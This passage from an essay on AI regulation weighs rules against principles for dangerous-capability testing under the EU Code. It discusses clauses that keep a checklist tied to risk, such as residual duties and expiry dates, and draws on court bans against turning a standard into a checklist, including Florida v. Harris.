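A requirement to test models for dangerous capabilities could be written at three levels of detail. The loosest version would require companies to use adequate testing methods. A middle version would name the types of capability to test, require independent testers, and require companies to factor the results into release decisions. The most specific version would prescribe the whole testing regime.

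In 2024, Schuett and colleagues thought this evaluation requirement should remain fairly abstract at all three levels, including technical standards, because evaluation was still more of an art than a science and had no established best practices. They also thought companies had the strongest technical staff and knew which elicitation techniques worked on their own models, so a government that prescribed the method might get weaker tests.

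For reporting, however, the same method favored specific rules, because governments already had a fairly clear idea of what information they needed and companies had reasons to withhold it. The Code largely fits this division. It lets companies design their own tests but sets several reporting deadlines and the number of test samples companies must supply.

Schuett and colleagues recommend that the regime as a whole start with broad principles, such as a duty to keep risk acceptable. They also recommend that regulators and independent third parties closely supervise how companies apply these principles, and that governments urgently build their own expertise. As good practices emerge and officials learn to judge them, more of the requirements can become rules.

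The recommendation depends on several assumptions, including that AI risks are changing quickly, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that large developers can cope with legal uncertainty. A central assumption is that regulators can judge a company's methods more easily than they could write detailed ones themselves. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if their assumptions prove wrong.

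They are also unsure whether developers' incentives to spend too little on safety favor rules or principles. A company that wants to save money may interpret a principle weakly, but it may also look for loopholes in a rule. Their answer is close supervision, so a principle without capable supervisors might be worse than a mediocre rule.

Events in 2026 make it harder to control when duties harden. The AI Office has begun paying contractors to develop tests, but its center of expertise is not due to start work until 2027. Companies can already copy METR's template and one another's published frameworks. Specific practices can therefore spread before officials know enough to judge them, which reverses the order that Schuett and colleagues recommend.

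Regulation can also become less specific over time. Schuett and colleagues note that US nuclear regulators began with specific requirements and adopted a more principle-based approach from the 1990s. But nuclear regulators initially knew more than the industry because the technology came from the military, and AI regulators do not have that advantage.

### Four ways to keep a checklist connected to risk

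Lawmakers and regulators can write safeguards into the list itself. The clauses below are invented examples for an AI code with a hacking test.

| Option | Possible clause | Who loses certainty? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual duty | "Passing the test does not excuse a provider that knows of a serious remaining risk" | Companies that pass |
| Equivalent alternatives | "A provider may use another method that gives at least equal protection" | Mainly companies that use another method |
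| Expiry date | "This threshold lapses after two years unless the regulator renews it" | Companies planning beyond two years |
| Published reasons | "The regulator shall publish the assumptions behind the threshold" | Companies whose circumstances differ from the assumptions |

A residual duty is the most direct protection against gaps, and US air-pollution law contains one in its later review of remaining risk. The Code has a weaker version in recital (i), an instruction to interpret its measures in light of their purpose. But a company under such a duty could complete the whole list and still break the law. To soften this, the regulator could order improvements whenever it found an unacceptable risk, but fine a company that had followed the list only if the company had ignored evidence it had. This could encourage companies to avoid collecting evidence, so the list would have to require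 monitoring.

The certainty companies would lose may be less valuable than they claim. In a similar case, clinical guidelines would have changed the outcome of only about 1% of malpractice claims.

Recital (f) of the Code offers credit for alternatives equivalent to the listed measures. This preserves certainty for companies that follow the list, but a company that tries something new bears the risk that officials will reject it, perhaps after release. An advance opinion from the regulator would reduce that risk, but it would have to arrive quickly, because a two-month wait could cost a developer more than the new method would save.

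An expiry date deals with old tests, but its effect depends on what happens if officials miss it. If the threshold disappears, companies return to the open duty just when the regulator is too busy to explain it. If the threshold continues automatically, the date achieves little. An old threshold could instead keep triggering safeguards for models above it but stop protecting companies whose models fall below it. The regulator could also schedule a review for when every new model passes the test, which could happen long before the two years are up.

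Some rules are not worth writing if they expire too soon. In the earlier example of Kaplow's model, fifteen providers would need about four years to use a rule often enough to justify the 1,000 it cost to write, so the rule would not be worth writing under a two-year limit. A regulator facing rapid change should therefore favor rules that are cheap to write and replace, and leave more difficult questions open for longer.

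Published reasons would make it easier to see when a threshold no longer fits. In the earlier worked example, the hosted model's threshold was calculated assuming ten attempts a year and safeguards that stopped 99% of them. If the regulator published those assumptions, anybody could see that the threshold did not apply to a model with downloadable weights. A company with 200 attempts a year would also know it needed a new calculation.

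Companies would lose some certainty, because competitors and campaigners could challenge a threshold whose assumptions had failed. But companies could better predict when the threshold might change. The regulator might have to keep details of possible attacks confidential, which would leave outsiders with an incomplete explanation.

### Rules against rulification

A higher authority can also forbid officials from turning a standard into a checklist. Coenen found that the US Supreme Court has done this in several fields. One of his examples is the Fourth Amendment rule that police may search a car if they have "probable cause", which the Court has described as a fair probability of finding contraband or evidence of a crime.

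In *Florida v. Harris*, police searched a car after a trained dog reacted to the smell of drugs. The Florida Supreme Court held that the dog's reaction was not enough to justify the search. The state also had to produce the dog's training and certification records, an explanation of what they meant, the dog's field records, and evidence of the officer's training and experience. Other evidence of the dog's reliability could not make up for missing field records.

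The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in 2013. It criticized the Florida court for creating a "strict evidentiary checklist" and told judges to consider all the circumstances. The duty still depended on probability, but the Court did not set a number. It had said in an earlier case that probable cause could not be reduced to percentages.

Lower courts seem to respond to such instructions. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court rejected categorical rules about when a court should order someone to stop infringing a patent. Coenen reports that at least three federal appeals courts later abandoned a presumption that infringement caused irreparable harm. He acknowledges that judges may sometimes cite these instructions to justify decisions they already wanted to make.

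A ban can slow hardening but cannot stop it, because people still learn something about the next case from each new decision. Besides creating uncertainty, a ban on developing general answers leaves higher courts with fewer attempts to learn from. The Florida court, for example, had been trying to address statewide problems, including the lack of a uniform certification standard for drug dogs and poor records of their mistakes.

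Coenen also warns that judges may keep using private rules of thumb and stop admitting it. An AI Office official who could not openly use a score of 40% as a cutoff might still approve every model below it and describe each decision as a review of all the circumstances. Companies would then face a hidden rule, which would give them less certainty than a published one. Requiring reasons for each decision would help, though an official could still apply the cutoff first and write the reasons afterwards.

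A milder instruction could discourage specific rules without banning them. Coenen suggests, for example, that a higher court might allow such rules only when necessary to control lower courts' decisions. This would leave room to experiment, but companies would have to guess when an exception applied.

He also mentions a ban that works in only one direction, which could suit AI particularly well, though he knew of no court that had adopted one. For AI, a high capability score could automatically trigger safeguards, but officials could not treat a low score as enough to show that the risk was acceptable. Developers of low-scoring models would be less certain of what they had to do than developers of high-scoring ones, because they would still have to answer questions about release, users and known misuse. The regulator could limit that burden by asking for a short account first and requiring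 a full assessment only if the answers gave cause for concern.
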